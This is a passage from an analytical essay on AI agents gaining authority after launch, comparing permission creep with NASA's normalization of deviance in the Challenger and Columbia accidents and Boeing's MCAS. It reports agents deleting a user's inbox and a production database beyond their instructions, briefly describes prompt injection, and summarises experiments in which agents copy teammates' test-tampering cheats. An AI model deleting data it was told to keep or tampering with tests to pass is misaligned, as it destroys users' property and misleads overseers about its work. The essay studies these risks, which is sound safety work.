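The wider access also increased the harm, since the same lapse in the toy inbox would have destroyed nothing she cared about. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which set off the failure. The toy inbox had been too small for that, so weeks of good behavior there could not have revealed the problem. The agent was able to delete mail in the real inbox from the moment it had access, and only an instruction in its working text prevented it from doing so. After the incident, it saved a rule to its memory about showing a plan and getting approval first, but this is another instruction and does not change the agent's permissions.

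All five premises hold in this case, including the one about motive, which Yue's own statement supports. But this is only one case, and it became famous partly because of who she is.

### Better models and new defaults

People may also extend an agent's authority because agents have improved. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Someone who intervenes less because the agent succeeds more often is responding to evidence that it is fit for the work.

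Anthropic doubts that better models are the whole explanation. It measured how long Claude Code works before it stops, and the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. This evidence is suggestive but not very strong, because users might take weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would smooth out any jump. A longer stretch of work also needn't involve more authority. The median stretch stayed at around 45 seconds, and the longest ones became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

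A vendor can also change the authority of many agents at once. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. Defaults that users had pinned or Team administrators had set stayed in force, while users who had set a different default without pinning it might see a one-time offer to switch. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through the API or a cloud provider still had to opt in for the time being. In October, Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans would get the same default the following week.

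The change gave more authority to every agent whose user switched from answering prompts to letting the classifier answer them, regardless of how long the agent had run. Anthropic justified the change with tests of the classifier, including an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, rather than with anyone's clean record. The tests provided new evidence about the safeguard in general, but they could not show whether a particular agent should have access to a particular database.

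For some users, auto mode added a check. It sets aside allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, so if a developer's rule had let every Python command through unexamined, a classifier now reviews those commands, though a person still does not. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### Whether the added authority is dangerous

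In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions.

The 0.8% figure probably understates how many deployments carry high stakes. Anthropic sampled individual calls, so coding agents that repeatedly edit files account for much of the total. Stakes also depend on what an agent could do, but an agent that is allowed to delete a customer database and never does so adds nothing to the figure. However, Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest-looking calls came from security evaluations and had no real consequences.

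A single sample can't show whether stakes are rising, but two other studies cover a longer period. Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers had published through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside software, and used downloads as a proxy for use. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Most of them support occupations with medium stakes, based on a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. MCP servers are packages that bundle such tools, and the number with some ability to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

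Stein counted installations rather than calls, and had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. The study also doesn't track how individual servers or agents changed. Old agents may have acquired tools for taking action, or new agents may have started out with them. If it was mainly the new agents, the study counts against the claim that stakes rise mainly after launch, because newer agents would be launching with higher stakes.

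Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has a similar limitation. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions devoted to operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. The average task's estimated value, based on what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace, rose by 27%, but price is a loose guide to how much harm a mistake could do. The roughly 400,000 sessions came from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each, which is too few to show how any one person's use changed.

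Users may also keep the dangerous steps for themselves. Breeanna Whitehead, a consultant who builds AI systems for executives, told Goldman about a client who wanted to automate all communication with investors. In the end, the agent drafted the emails and a human decided whether to send them. If most people kept such steps for themselves, an agent's authority could grow for a long time without raising the stakes much. But the interpreter rules in many settings files suggest that many people don't, since a rule that allows every Python command lets the agent delete a folder as well as run a test.

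### Whether launch checks cover later authority

A check at launch can cover authority granted later only if somebody foresaw it. Vendors test their models before release, but Anthropic concludes that an agent's autonomy depends on the model, the user and the product together, and that tests before deployment cannot fully characterize it. For example, evaluators cannot observe in advance which approval prompts a user will switch off months later. Wang and colleagues describe how much an agent does between points of human involvement as "a property fixed at deployment", but users can change it at any time by granting standing approvals. This matters little for their analysis, because they coded each incident by the arrangement in place when the failure occurred. Zhang and Zhang point out that the agent itself may also no longer match what the user evaluated if it learns or gets a new model.

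Later reviews could fill the gap, but researchers have given them little attention. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent memory, found that only 72 dealt with authority. The literature has mechanisms for granting and checking permissions, but almost none for revoking them dynamically, letting them expire, or auditing whether the authority behind an action was still current.

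Organizations also seem to control and monitor agents unevenly. Only 22% of respondents to a Cloud Security Alliance survey said their organizations apply access frameworks very consistently to agents. In the survey that Zorz reports, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that organizations plan to lock an agent down once they understand it better, but rarely reach that point.

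*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files and found that 58% had only one commit, meaning that nobody had recorded a change since adding the file. These files are poor evidence of whether permissions grew or whether anyone reviewed them, because the median file was just four months old and only 31 files declared explicit permissions.

A launch check could cover later growth if the reviewer assessed the agent as if it already had every permission the organization might give it, or set a limit that later extensions may not cross. Either approach would make the fifth premise false for that deployment, but neither seems common. When respondents in Zorz's survey named their two main controls for AI, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least common choice.

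### When the risks would arrive

To the extent that the argument holds, a model's release date is a poor guide to when its harms will appear. Anthropic finds that models could handle more autonomy than people currently give them, a gap it calls a deployment overhang. If so, agents' authority could keep growing for some time even if models stopped improving.

Suppose that an agent becomes able to do serious damage eight months after launch, as the support-mailbox agent did, and that the number of deployments doubles every four months with none retired. At any given time, only a quarter of deployments are then old enough to be dangerous. If all launches stopped tomorrow, the number of dangerous deployments would still quadruple over the next eight months. A low incident count during a boom would partly reflect how young the agents are. Many deployments may well be young, since two-thirds of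 the files in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* were less than six months old, although a file's age is only a rough indication of a deployment's age.

There is no such delay for agents that have broad access on their first day. Their risks arrive as fast as organizations adopt them, and the surveys suggest there are many such agents. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim, that stakes rise inside some deployments after the launch checks. Nobody has shown that this rise accounts for most of the risk.

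New defaults complicate the timing further because they raise authority in many deployments on the same day and change where new deployments begin. The auto-approval curve from early 2026 comes from a product that asked new users for approval by default. Since August, many new users have started in auto mode, so their agents have some of the authority in the first session that used to build up over hundreds of sessions.

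## Normalization of deviance in safety science

Stakes may rise after launch partly because people extend an agent's authority when nothing has gone wrong. Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance by studying similar reasoning at NASA. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986. The shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. NASA had known for four years that gas sometimes damaged the rubber seals in these joints, but kept flying.

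### The standard and the first damage

The contractor Morton Thiokol built each booster from steel cases stacked end to end. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, sealed each joint between cases, and a layer of putty shielded them from the heat. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. The original standard therefore allowed no damage to them. NASA also required such systems to be fail-safe, meaning that the shuttle could suffer a failure and still end its mission successfully. The secondary O-ring served as the backup if the primary failed.

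A test in 1977 cast doubt on the secondary O-ring, the joint's backup seal. When engineers pressurized a case with water, the two sides of the joint bent apart, although the design analysis had predicted that they would press together. The secondary O-ring could then lose contact with the metal. Thiokol's engineers did not expect this to cause serious trouble. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster program for NASA, disagreed, and in a 1979 memo they called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". In 1980 NASA still classified the joint as having a backup. It withdrew that classification in December 1982, after more tests, and officially listed the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. The joint no longer met the fail-safe requirement, and headquarters signed a formal waiver in March 1983. Several managers still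 believed that the secondary O-ring would work in all but the worst cases.

The first damage had appeared on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, when gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. This was the worst erosion ever found on a primary O-ring in a joint between cases. Nobody raised it at any level of review before the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in the system that tracked other anomalies. NASA therefore flew the shuttle again without having decided to accept erosion.

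### How erosion became acceptable

NASA formally accepted O-ring erosion after flight 41-B in February 1984, when inspectors found it in two joints. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a laboratory test had shown that an O-ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Marshall's staff recorded that the problem required no remedial action and did not constrain future launches. On March 30, headquarters approved the next flight on the same reasoning. The limit on acceptable erosion had risen from zero in the original design to 0.090 inches, with a margin of about 5%, so engineers could now describe later erosion as within limits.

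The leak test was probably making O-ring damage more frequent. After assembly, technicians forced air between the two O-rings in a joint to see whether they leaked. Putty could hide a leak at low pressure, so NASA raised the pressure. The air then blew holes in the putty, through which jets of hot gas could reach the O-ring. In the joints between cases, damage had appeared on only one of the first nine flights, but it appeared on more than half of flights after the test pressure there rose to 200 pounds per square inch. Managers knew about this side effect and accepted it because they wanted to be sure that each joint passed the test.

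In January 1985, flight 51-C took off with its O-rings at 53°F, colder than on any earlier flight. Soot got past primary O-rings before they sealed, and heat affected a secondary O-ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made this more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way, but concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". By the time the issue reached headquarters, an 18-page analysis had shrunk to one page. Marshall justified the risk to headquarters partly by citing the redundancy of the seals, which NASA had officially stopped counting on two years earlier, and did not mention temperature.

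Erosion soon exceeded the new limit too. In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from a booster on flight 51-B and found that the primary O-ring had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed. The secondary had held, but gas had eroded it as well. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, told the commission that the 0.090-inch maximum was based on the assumption that the primary O-ring would seal. He imposed a launch constraint, a formal flag on an unresolved safety problem, and then waived it for each of the next six flights. NASA blamed the failure on a leak check done at too low a pressure, and raised the pressure. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the other joints was suspect too. He replied that those joints had already had the higher-pressure leak check.

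Thiokol was working slowly on a redesign. In December 1985 Marshall asked the company to close problems that had been open for six months or more, and Thiokol's Brian Russell recommended closing the O-ring problem although nobody had fixed it. When the commission's chairman asked why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the Challenger launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error.

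### The reversed burden of proof

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected temperatures at the launch site to fall into the twenties (°F) by morning. That evening, Thiokol's engineers told NASA in a teleconference that they would not recommend launching with O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules.

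Thiokol's staff then left the call for half an hour to talk among themselves. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior manager asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol reversed its recommendation. Lund later told the commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." In an ordinary review, the contractor had to show that the rocket was ready to fly.

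The engineers could not meet this reversed burden of proof. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals did not fail even on Challenger, so any proof that they all would fail must have been wrong. At most, the engineers could have shown that cold made failure more likely. Boisjoly believed this but admitted he could not quantify it, and someone on the call objected that soot had also got past an O-ring at 75°F.

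No one that night used the full flight record, which showed that damage was more common at lower temperatures. Managers compared the temperatures only of flights that had damage, and those showed no clear pattern. The commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on only three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below. Challenger's joints were much colder than that, at about 31°F.

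### Feynman on past success as a safety margin

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, Feynman attacked how officials had used the earlier flights. Erosion on flight 51-C had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made an O-ring fail in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the O-ring to a bridge designed to hold three times its expected load, to allow for unexpected loads and weak materials. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because the design did not allow for any crack.

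The crack is also a sign that the engineers have misunderstood something, so they have little basis for saying that the next one will be no deeper. Thiokol had a mathematical model of erosion, but Feynman noted that it relied on a curve fitted to data from a similar material, with some data points at twice the curve's value and others at half. Damage varied between flights and between joints for reasons nobody fully understood. The next flight could therefore easily produce worse damage than any before it.

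Feynman found a similar loosening of standards in the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger. NASA's original rule let an engine fly for half as long as two test engines had run without failure, and US aviation regulators count a cracked turbine blade as a failure. NASA later applied the rule to separate components. When blades in one fuel pump cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set their limit at 1,375 seconds instead of half that. Finally, it was argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman conceded that this might be safe if cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but the engine had passed only because the definition of failure had changed.

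### Why Vaughan rejects the picture of a gamble

Feynman likened NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, and the commission found that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risk "apparently because they 'got away with it last time.'" In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she too first assumed misconduct, but changed her mind after checking three supposed rule violations against NASA's documents and finding that managers had followed the rules. Feynman, for example, had been astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" in the booster documents. Vaughan found them in documents for other shuttle parts as well, because NASA required engineers to decide before each launch whether the remaining risks were acceptable.

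The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves judged O-ring erosion acceptable in earlier analyses. In Vaughan's reconstruction, engineers repeatedly found damage after a flight, treated it as a sign of danger, analyzed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The success of the next mission then made that decision a precedent. Vaughan points out that NASA often delayed launches. It had put off Challenger's last flight three times, and the booster engineers had once held up a launch for two months. These delays are hard to reconcile with the view that managers would knowingly risk a crew to keep to a schedule.

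Production pressure still matters in Vaughan's account, but it works by shaping what people regard as normal. Budget cuts had pushed NASA to run the shuttle like a production line, and engineers were used to compromising between safety, cost and time. Flights continued by default, and engineers needed a strong case that a part was unsafe to stop and redesign it. One booster manager told Vaughan about spending far more time on the parachutes than on the joints, because a booster whose parachutes failed sank and was expensive to replace, whereas on the joints "we were just eroding O-rings."

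Vaughan uses the term structural secrecy for the way an organization's structure can hide how serious a problem is even when nobody conceals it. People throughout NASA knew about the O-ring damage, but day-long arguments at the lowest level of review were condensed to two pages and ten minutes at the top, and safety staff depended on the engineers to tell them what was serious. The pattern of damage was also confusing. Several flights without damage might follow one with damage, which suggested that a fix had worked. Some damage seemed to come from freak conditions, such as the record cold of January 1985, and later damage became so common that it looked routine.

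The culture of following rules added to people's confidence, because those who had completed every required analysis and review believed they had done everything possible for safety. Vaughan's conclusion that conformity caused the disaster goes further than the evidence allows. Marshall's managers may have sincerely believed the joint was safe, but they did not follow all the rules. Vaughan describes a launch constraint as a demand for an extra review, which matches Mulloy's testimony. However, a 1980 letter from Marshall defined it as staying in force until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. NASA also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management. The commission found that Marshall had not done so, and it found no mention of this constraint or its waivers in any briefing for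 a readiness review.

Feynman's comparison to Russian roulette makes him seem to disagree with Vaughan more than he does. He also wrote that officials "fooled themselves" into thinking they understood the erosion, which implies that they were not knowingly gambling. He objected to inferring that future flights were safe because earlier ones had survived, and Vaughan explains why competent people found that inference convincing.

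Boisjoly objected when he read Vaughan's manuscript. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. If NASA's culture determined what everyone decided, it is unclear why he and Thompson fought the launch when others around them did not. But Boisjoly's conduct also gives Vaughan's account some support. He had regarded the earlier erosion as an acceptable risk, and neither he nor anyone else at Thiokol spoke up when NASA asked for objections at the end of the teleconference.

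### Columbia and the foam strikes

In February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit a wing. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights. Vaughan recounts in *System Effects* (2005) that a few days after the accident, the shuttle program manager Ron Dittemore held up a piece of foam of about that size and dismissed it as a probable cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it." The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had normalized foam strikes much as it had normalized O-ring erosion before the Challenger accident, and that it had not fixed the organizational causes of that accident.

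After Challenger, NASA transferred managers or let them retire early, set up better systems for tracking anomalies, and let engineers take part in the whole readiness review. It also created a safety office, but did not give it the direct authority over other safety staff that the 1986 commission had asked for. The safety offices at NASA's centers still got their money from the activities they oversaw. Budget decisions by the White House and Congress then undermined some of the other changes. Vaughan argues that the commission focused too much on individual managers and procedures and left out the outside pressures that made NASA value production so highly.

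Vaughan worked on the board's staff, and according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a book published by NASA, she largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents. The board's finding therefore does not independently confirm her theory. Even so, the recurrence suggests that an organization can study a disaster closely, correct many of the faults investigators identify, and still reason the same way about a different part.

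### MCAS, an automatic controller that outgrew its assessment

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses MCAS, a flight-control program on the Boeing 737 MAX, as one of three historical cases before applying Vaughan's concept to AI companies. Boeing added MCAS because larger engines had changed how the plane handled. The program could push the plane's nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It began as a minor system for rare situations in which the nose pointed steeply upward. During development, Boeing expanded its authority and made it rely on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. Each change came with an assessment that it was acceptable.

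In aviation, a controller's authority is how far it can move the plane's control surfaces. Boeing's first hazard assessment covered a version of MCAS with authority to move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. The version that entered service could move it by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, and could do so repeatedly. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots could not overcome it, and 346 people died.

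The MCAS case resembles permission creep more than it resembles the O-ring history, because the controller gained authority in steps until the original assessment no longer described what it could do. But this happened before airlines had flown the plane, so a long record of safe service cannot have been the reason for the extra authority. Boeing wanted better handling in more conditions, and it was under pressure to finish quickly and avoid costly simulator training for pilots. Authority can therefore outgrow its assessment even without a clean operating record.

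### Related accounts of drift

Several other researchers have described how organizations gradually become less safe, and writers often conflate their ideas with Vaughan's. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pictured work as moving within three boundaries: financial failure, excessive workload, and unsafe performance. Managers push away from financial failure and workers push away from excessive workload, so the work tends to migrate toward unsafe performance. In Rasmussen's model, a crew can cross the safety boundary without ever seeing a warning, whereas the engineers in Vaughan's O-ring case saw warnings and explained them away.

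Scott Snook's idea of practical drift comes from *Friendly Fire* (2000), his study of how US fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Local units had slowly moved away from the written procedures because their own ways of working suited daily conditions better. This did no harm until a situation arose in which each unit relied on the others to follow those procedures. In Snook's theory, the gap between rules and practice grows. Normalization of deviance can close such a gap by changing the rule, as NASA did when it accepted up to 0.090 inches of O-ring erosion.

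In *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988), William Starbuck and Frances Milliken argue that success convinces people that a system has more safety margin than it needs, so they deliberately trim the margin to save money or improve performance, and continue until something fails. Fine-tuning therefore begins with a deliberate change to a working system, whereas normalization can begin with an unplanned fault, such as the first eroded O-ring.

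Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) is the broadest of these accounts. As Barkett and colleagues summarize his view, organizations under sustained competitive pressure drift toward the limits of safe operation, and each small adaptation makes the next one easier to rationalize. Dekker draws on complexity theory to argue that harm can emerge from interactions between parts that each work as intended, so his theory can cover accidents in which no one departed from a standard. Vaughan's theory applies only when someone departs from a standard, which makes it narrower but easier to check against records.

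### Drift or learning?

The main criticism of all these theories is that drift is easy to recognize only in hindsight. NASA's engineers found an unexpected effect, analyzed it, tested how much damage the seal could tolerate and set a limit, much as engineers do with any new machine. If Thiokol had finished its redesign before a launch in freezing weather, people might now describe the episode as learning. Every mission produced unexpected faults in many parts, and NASA had given more than 700 parts the same criticality ranking as the boosters. After an accident, investigators can find earlier warnings about the part that failed, but there may have been similar warnings about parts that never failed.

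Vaughan makes a similar criticism of the 1986 commission. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, but the commission called only the seven who opposed the launch. It also examined the risk charts for the boosters but not for other parts, so it did not see how common the phrase "acceptable risk" was. She cites Starbuck and Milliken on the tendency to look back from a bad outcome for the bad decisions that led to it. To avoid this, she reconstructed each decision in order, using what people knew at the time. This helps show what they were thinking, but it doesn't remove the selection problem, because she too studied the boosters after an accident.

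One can often distinguish learning from drift before knowing the outcome by asking why the limit moved. Engineers have learned something if they can explain the effect and predict when it will get worse. By the summer of 1985, the O-ring analysis had failed that test, since one ring had eroded by nearly twice the supposed maximum. By contrast, engineers changed the shape of the shuttle's turbine blades and treated their surfaces, and the new blades had not cracked by the time Feynman wrote. That looks like learning, unlike declaring that a cracked blade had not failed. The test is imperfect, because a relaxed rule can turn out to be safe and a convincing explanation can turn out to be wrong.

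The recurrence at NASA is a weaker reply, because investigators examined the foam history only after Columbia was lost. The theory would gain more support if researchers used it to identify dangerous practices in advance, then compared the outcomes of those practices with the outcomes of practices they had judged safe.

Normalization of deviance does not seem peculiar to NASA. Barkett and colleagues cite a systematic review of 33 studies that found consistent evidence of it in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. They take this to mean that it arises wherever organizations manage risk under competitive pressure. The review supports the idea that the process is widespread, but it doesn't show how often the process leads to an accident. To estimate that, researchers would also need to know how many organizations relaxed a standard and came to no harm. Barkett and colleagues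 note that the detailed records needed for such research usually become public only after a disaster.

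## Whether the concept fits AI agents

Vaughan's concept of normalization of deviance fits the way an organization runs an AI agent if four conditions hold:

1. The organization had a safety standard of its own.
2. People repeatedly departed from it.
3. Nobody noticed any harm from the departures.
4. People therefore came to see the departures as acceptable.

The fourth condition is the hardest to establish because it concerns what people think. A rewritten rule or a routine waiver is good evidence for it. Guilt is evidence against it, because someone who feels guilty about departing from a standard still believes in it. Willison (2026) told two Anthropic employees in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that he still mostly ran Claude Code with its permission prompts off and felt "incredibly guilty about it", so he had departed from the standard without normalizing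 the departure.

### Three ways to relax control

Suppose a firm's policy requires staff to read every command before approving it. Staff start approving commands without reading them, nothing breaks, and after some months they teach new colleagues to press "yes" straight away. All four conditions now hold. They did not all hold in the first weeks, when staff still knew they were breaking the policy.

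If the firm with the support-mailbox agent never had a rule about what an agent may do, it has no standard to depart from when it widens access after each quiet period. A commentary in Fortune (2026) warns that agents can quietly accumulate permissions in organizations without clear standards for access. Barkett and colleagues make a similar point about AI developers, arguing that common practice becomes the baseline where no mature standard exists. Vaughan's concept concerns a standard that the organization itself has adopted, so least privilege is relevant only if the firm has adopted it. If the firm's security policy already demands least privilege for all software, widening the agent's access violates the firm's own rule, even if the policy never mentions agents.

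Anthropic's Claude Code team relaxed human review according to a plan. Team member Cat Wu told Willison that people originally reviewed every change to the product's code. The team stopped requiring human review of certain files once an automated reviewer was catching every issue in changes to them. After an incident, the team adds the changes that caused it to a test set, and future versions of the reviewer have to catch them. The transition took more than six months, and designated owners still review the most critical changes by hand. By this account, the team revised its standard based on evidence rather than departing from it, so the second condition fails. The team does get less evidence over time, because once people stop reviewing a file, it will learn of missed problems there mainly through incidents.

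A written plan doesn't prevent normalization of deviance. NASA had procedures too, and used them to raise the limit on O-ring erosion after the damage had appeared. A plan protects against this only if the firm sets the criterion for each step in advance and refuses to take the step when the agent doesn't meet it. Barkett and colleagues add that a staged rollout repeats NASA's reversed burden of proof if each new stage begins unless somebody shows that the system has failed.

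| | Approving prompts unread, against policy | Widening access where no standard existed | Widening access under a written plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior standard | Yes | No | Yes |
| Repeated departure | Yes | No | No, while the firm keeps to the plan |
| No noticed harm | Yes | Yes | Yes, or the plan deals with it |
| Changed view of what is acceptable | Yes, once staff treat it as normal | Possibly | Yes, on criteria set in advance |
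| Normalization of deviance | Yes | No | No |
| Permission creep | Debatable | Yes, if nobody assesses the steps together | No, if each review covers the agent's whole authority |

Only the practice of leaving prompts unread clearly qualifies as normalization of deviance. Whether it also counts as permission creep is debatable, because a person still formally decides on each action but no longer thinks about it.

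Permission creep can also occur without normalization of deviance. Summer Yue gave her agent access to her real inbox after it had done well on a toy one, and she mentions no rule that this broke. Normalization of deviance can also occur without permission creep. Suppose a firm requires a monthly check of an agent's logs, staff skip it without consequence, and eventually nobody thinks the check is necessary. The firm has normalized a departure from its standard, but the agent has the same authority it had at launch. The distinction affects the remedy because a firm can return to a rule it has drifted from, but must write one first if it never had one.

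### Who has made the comparison

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's concept to AI in his December 2025 essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, on the blog Embrace the Red. In passages that Willison quotes, Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable even though the models don't consistently follow instructions. This is most dangerous when an attacker is involved, for example through prompt injection, which hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. Companies let the output trigger consequential actions, and because this usually goes well, they become less cautious over time or drop human oversight. Rehberger writes that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

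That inference is even weaker for agents than it was for O-rings. Hot gas tested the shuttle's joints on every flight, but an agent may have a clean record only because nobody has tried to attack it. The essay fits the third and fourth conditions well. It fits the first two only where a company once required checks on model output and then let them lapse. A vendor that trusted the output from the beginning was careless, but it did not gradually relax a standard of its own.

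Willison endorsed the essay and said it addressed a worry he had held for some time. In January 2026, he predicted a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year (Willison, 2026, *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*). He admitted to running these agents "practically as root", with almost unlimited control of his computer, and to thinking "oh, it's fine" each time his computer came to no harm. He also conceded that every six months he had predicted a major prompt injection attack, and that it had not yet happened.

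Those failed predictions show that the concept is hard to use as a warning. If every quiet period counts as evidence that people are normalizing danger, no amount of safe operation could count against the idea. Willison's definition makes this more likely because it leaves out the prior standard in Vaughan's. He describes people who get used to operating unsafely because nothing bad has happened yet. Most permission creep would fit that definition, but someone would first have to show that the practice is unsafe.

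Barkett and colleagues make the most developed argument, in a September 2026 paper about companies that build AI rather than people who deploy agents. They identify four mechanisms behind past disasters and find all of them at AI developers. Competition creates production pressure. Each model released without catastrophe gives false assurance about the next. Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases, a form of structural secrecy. Independent oversight is weak because developers largely define and run the evaluations meant to constrain them.

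The first two mechanisms carry over easily to firms that use agents, since approval prompts slow work and a clean record is reassuring. Structural secrecy could arise in a large firm where the people who grant permissions never see the agent's logs. The loss of independent oversight carries over less well, because many deployments probably never had an outside overseer.

Barkett and colleagues call their contribution "conceptual rather than empirical" and write that "consistency is not proof". For example, the resignations of safety researchers from AI companies fit normalization, but they also fit organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. The paper proposes a partial way to distinguish the two by looking at when a company revises its safety policies. Revisions should follow new safety information if the company is learning, and competitive events if it is normalizing deviance.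 A firm could similarly check whether it tends to relax its agents' rules after a test or before a deadline.

### How agents differ from the shuttle

An administrator can revoke an agent's permission in seconds, whereas NASA had to redesign its booster joints to fix them. Because it is so easy to return to the old standard, people have less reason to explain a warning away. But revocation helps only if someone acts in time, and the coding agent at PocketOS took about nine seconds to delete a production database. Revocation also becomes disruptive once a firm depends on the agent, because if the support staff have moved to other jobs, nobody is left to answer the mail.

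Agents also fail more often than shuttles, usually with smaller consequences. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch, and a busy agent can take that many actions in a few minutes. Frequent small failures give a firm more chances to learn from mistakes it can survive. But they can also become routine, as O-ring erosion did, and they may reveal little about rare, serious failures. Barkett and colleagues point out that engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure the damage, while the line between an anomaly and normal behavior in an AI system is often unclear. This is only partly true of agents, because a good log records exactly which command an agent ran, though not why the model generated it.

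Normalization at NASA took years, but a single model update can change thousands of deployments in a day. After the update, the track record that people relied on is for a different model. Willison told Wu that he knew which tasks he could trust Claude Opus 4.8 to do without close review, but not how to build that trust quickly in a new model. Wu replied that before switching to a new model, her team runs its whole test set on it and checks that it does better. She also said that customers take a long time to build good tests, so many probably have to rely on experience with the old model.

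Finally, Vaughan's theory is about organizations, and many agents have a single user. Someone who runs a coding agent alone has no hierarchy that shortens warnings on their way up and no formal review that turns a decision into a precedent. That leaves ordinary overconfidence, which doesn't require a sociological theory. But individual users still pick up norms from people around them. Thariq Shihipar, also on the Claude Code team, told Willison that auto mode now felt as if it had always existed, and that he no longer remembered pressing "allow". Wu said almost everyone at Anthropic uses it. The norm there has clearly changed, but Anthropic had tested the classifier that replaced the prompts, so this is not evidence of deviance.

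### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

Agents can also change their behavior after seeing a violation go unpunished. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as one agent. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing their design and analysis in advance, and used six commercial models, though OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna accounts for about four-fifths of the agents.

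Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Agents had instructions not to tamper with the tests or tailor code to them, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Doing either to pass the faulty test counted as cheating. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, in which an automated check had marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

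The effect varied by model. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1 cheated in 86% of cases, up from 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra in 58%, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Agents saw the code of six neighbors, without labels showing whether it had been accepted. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

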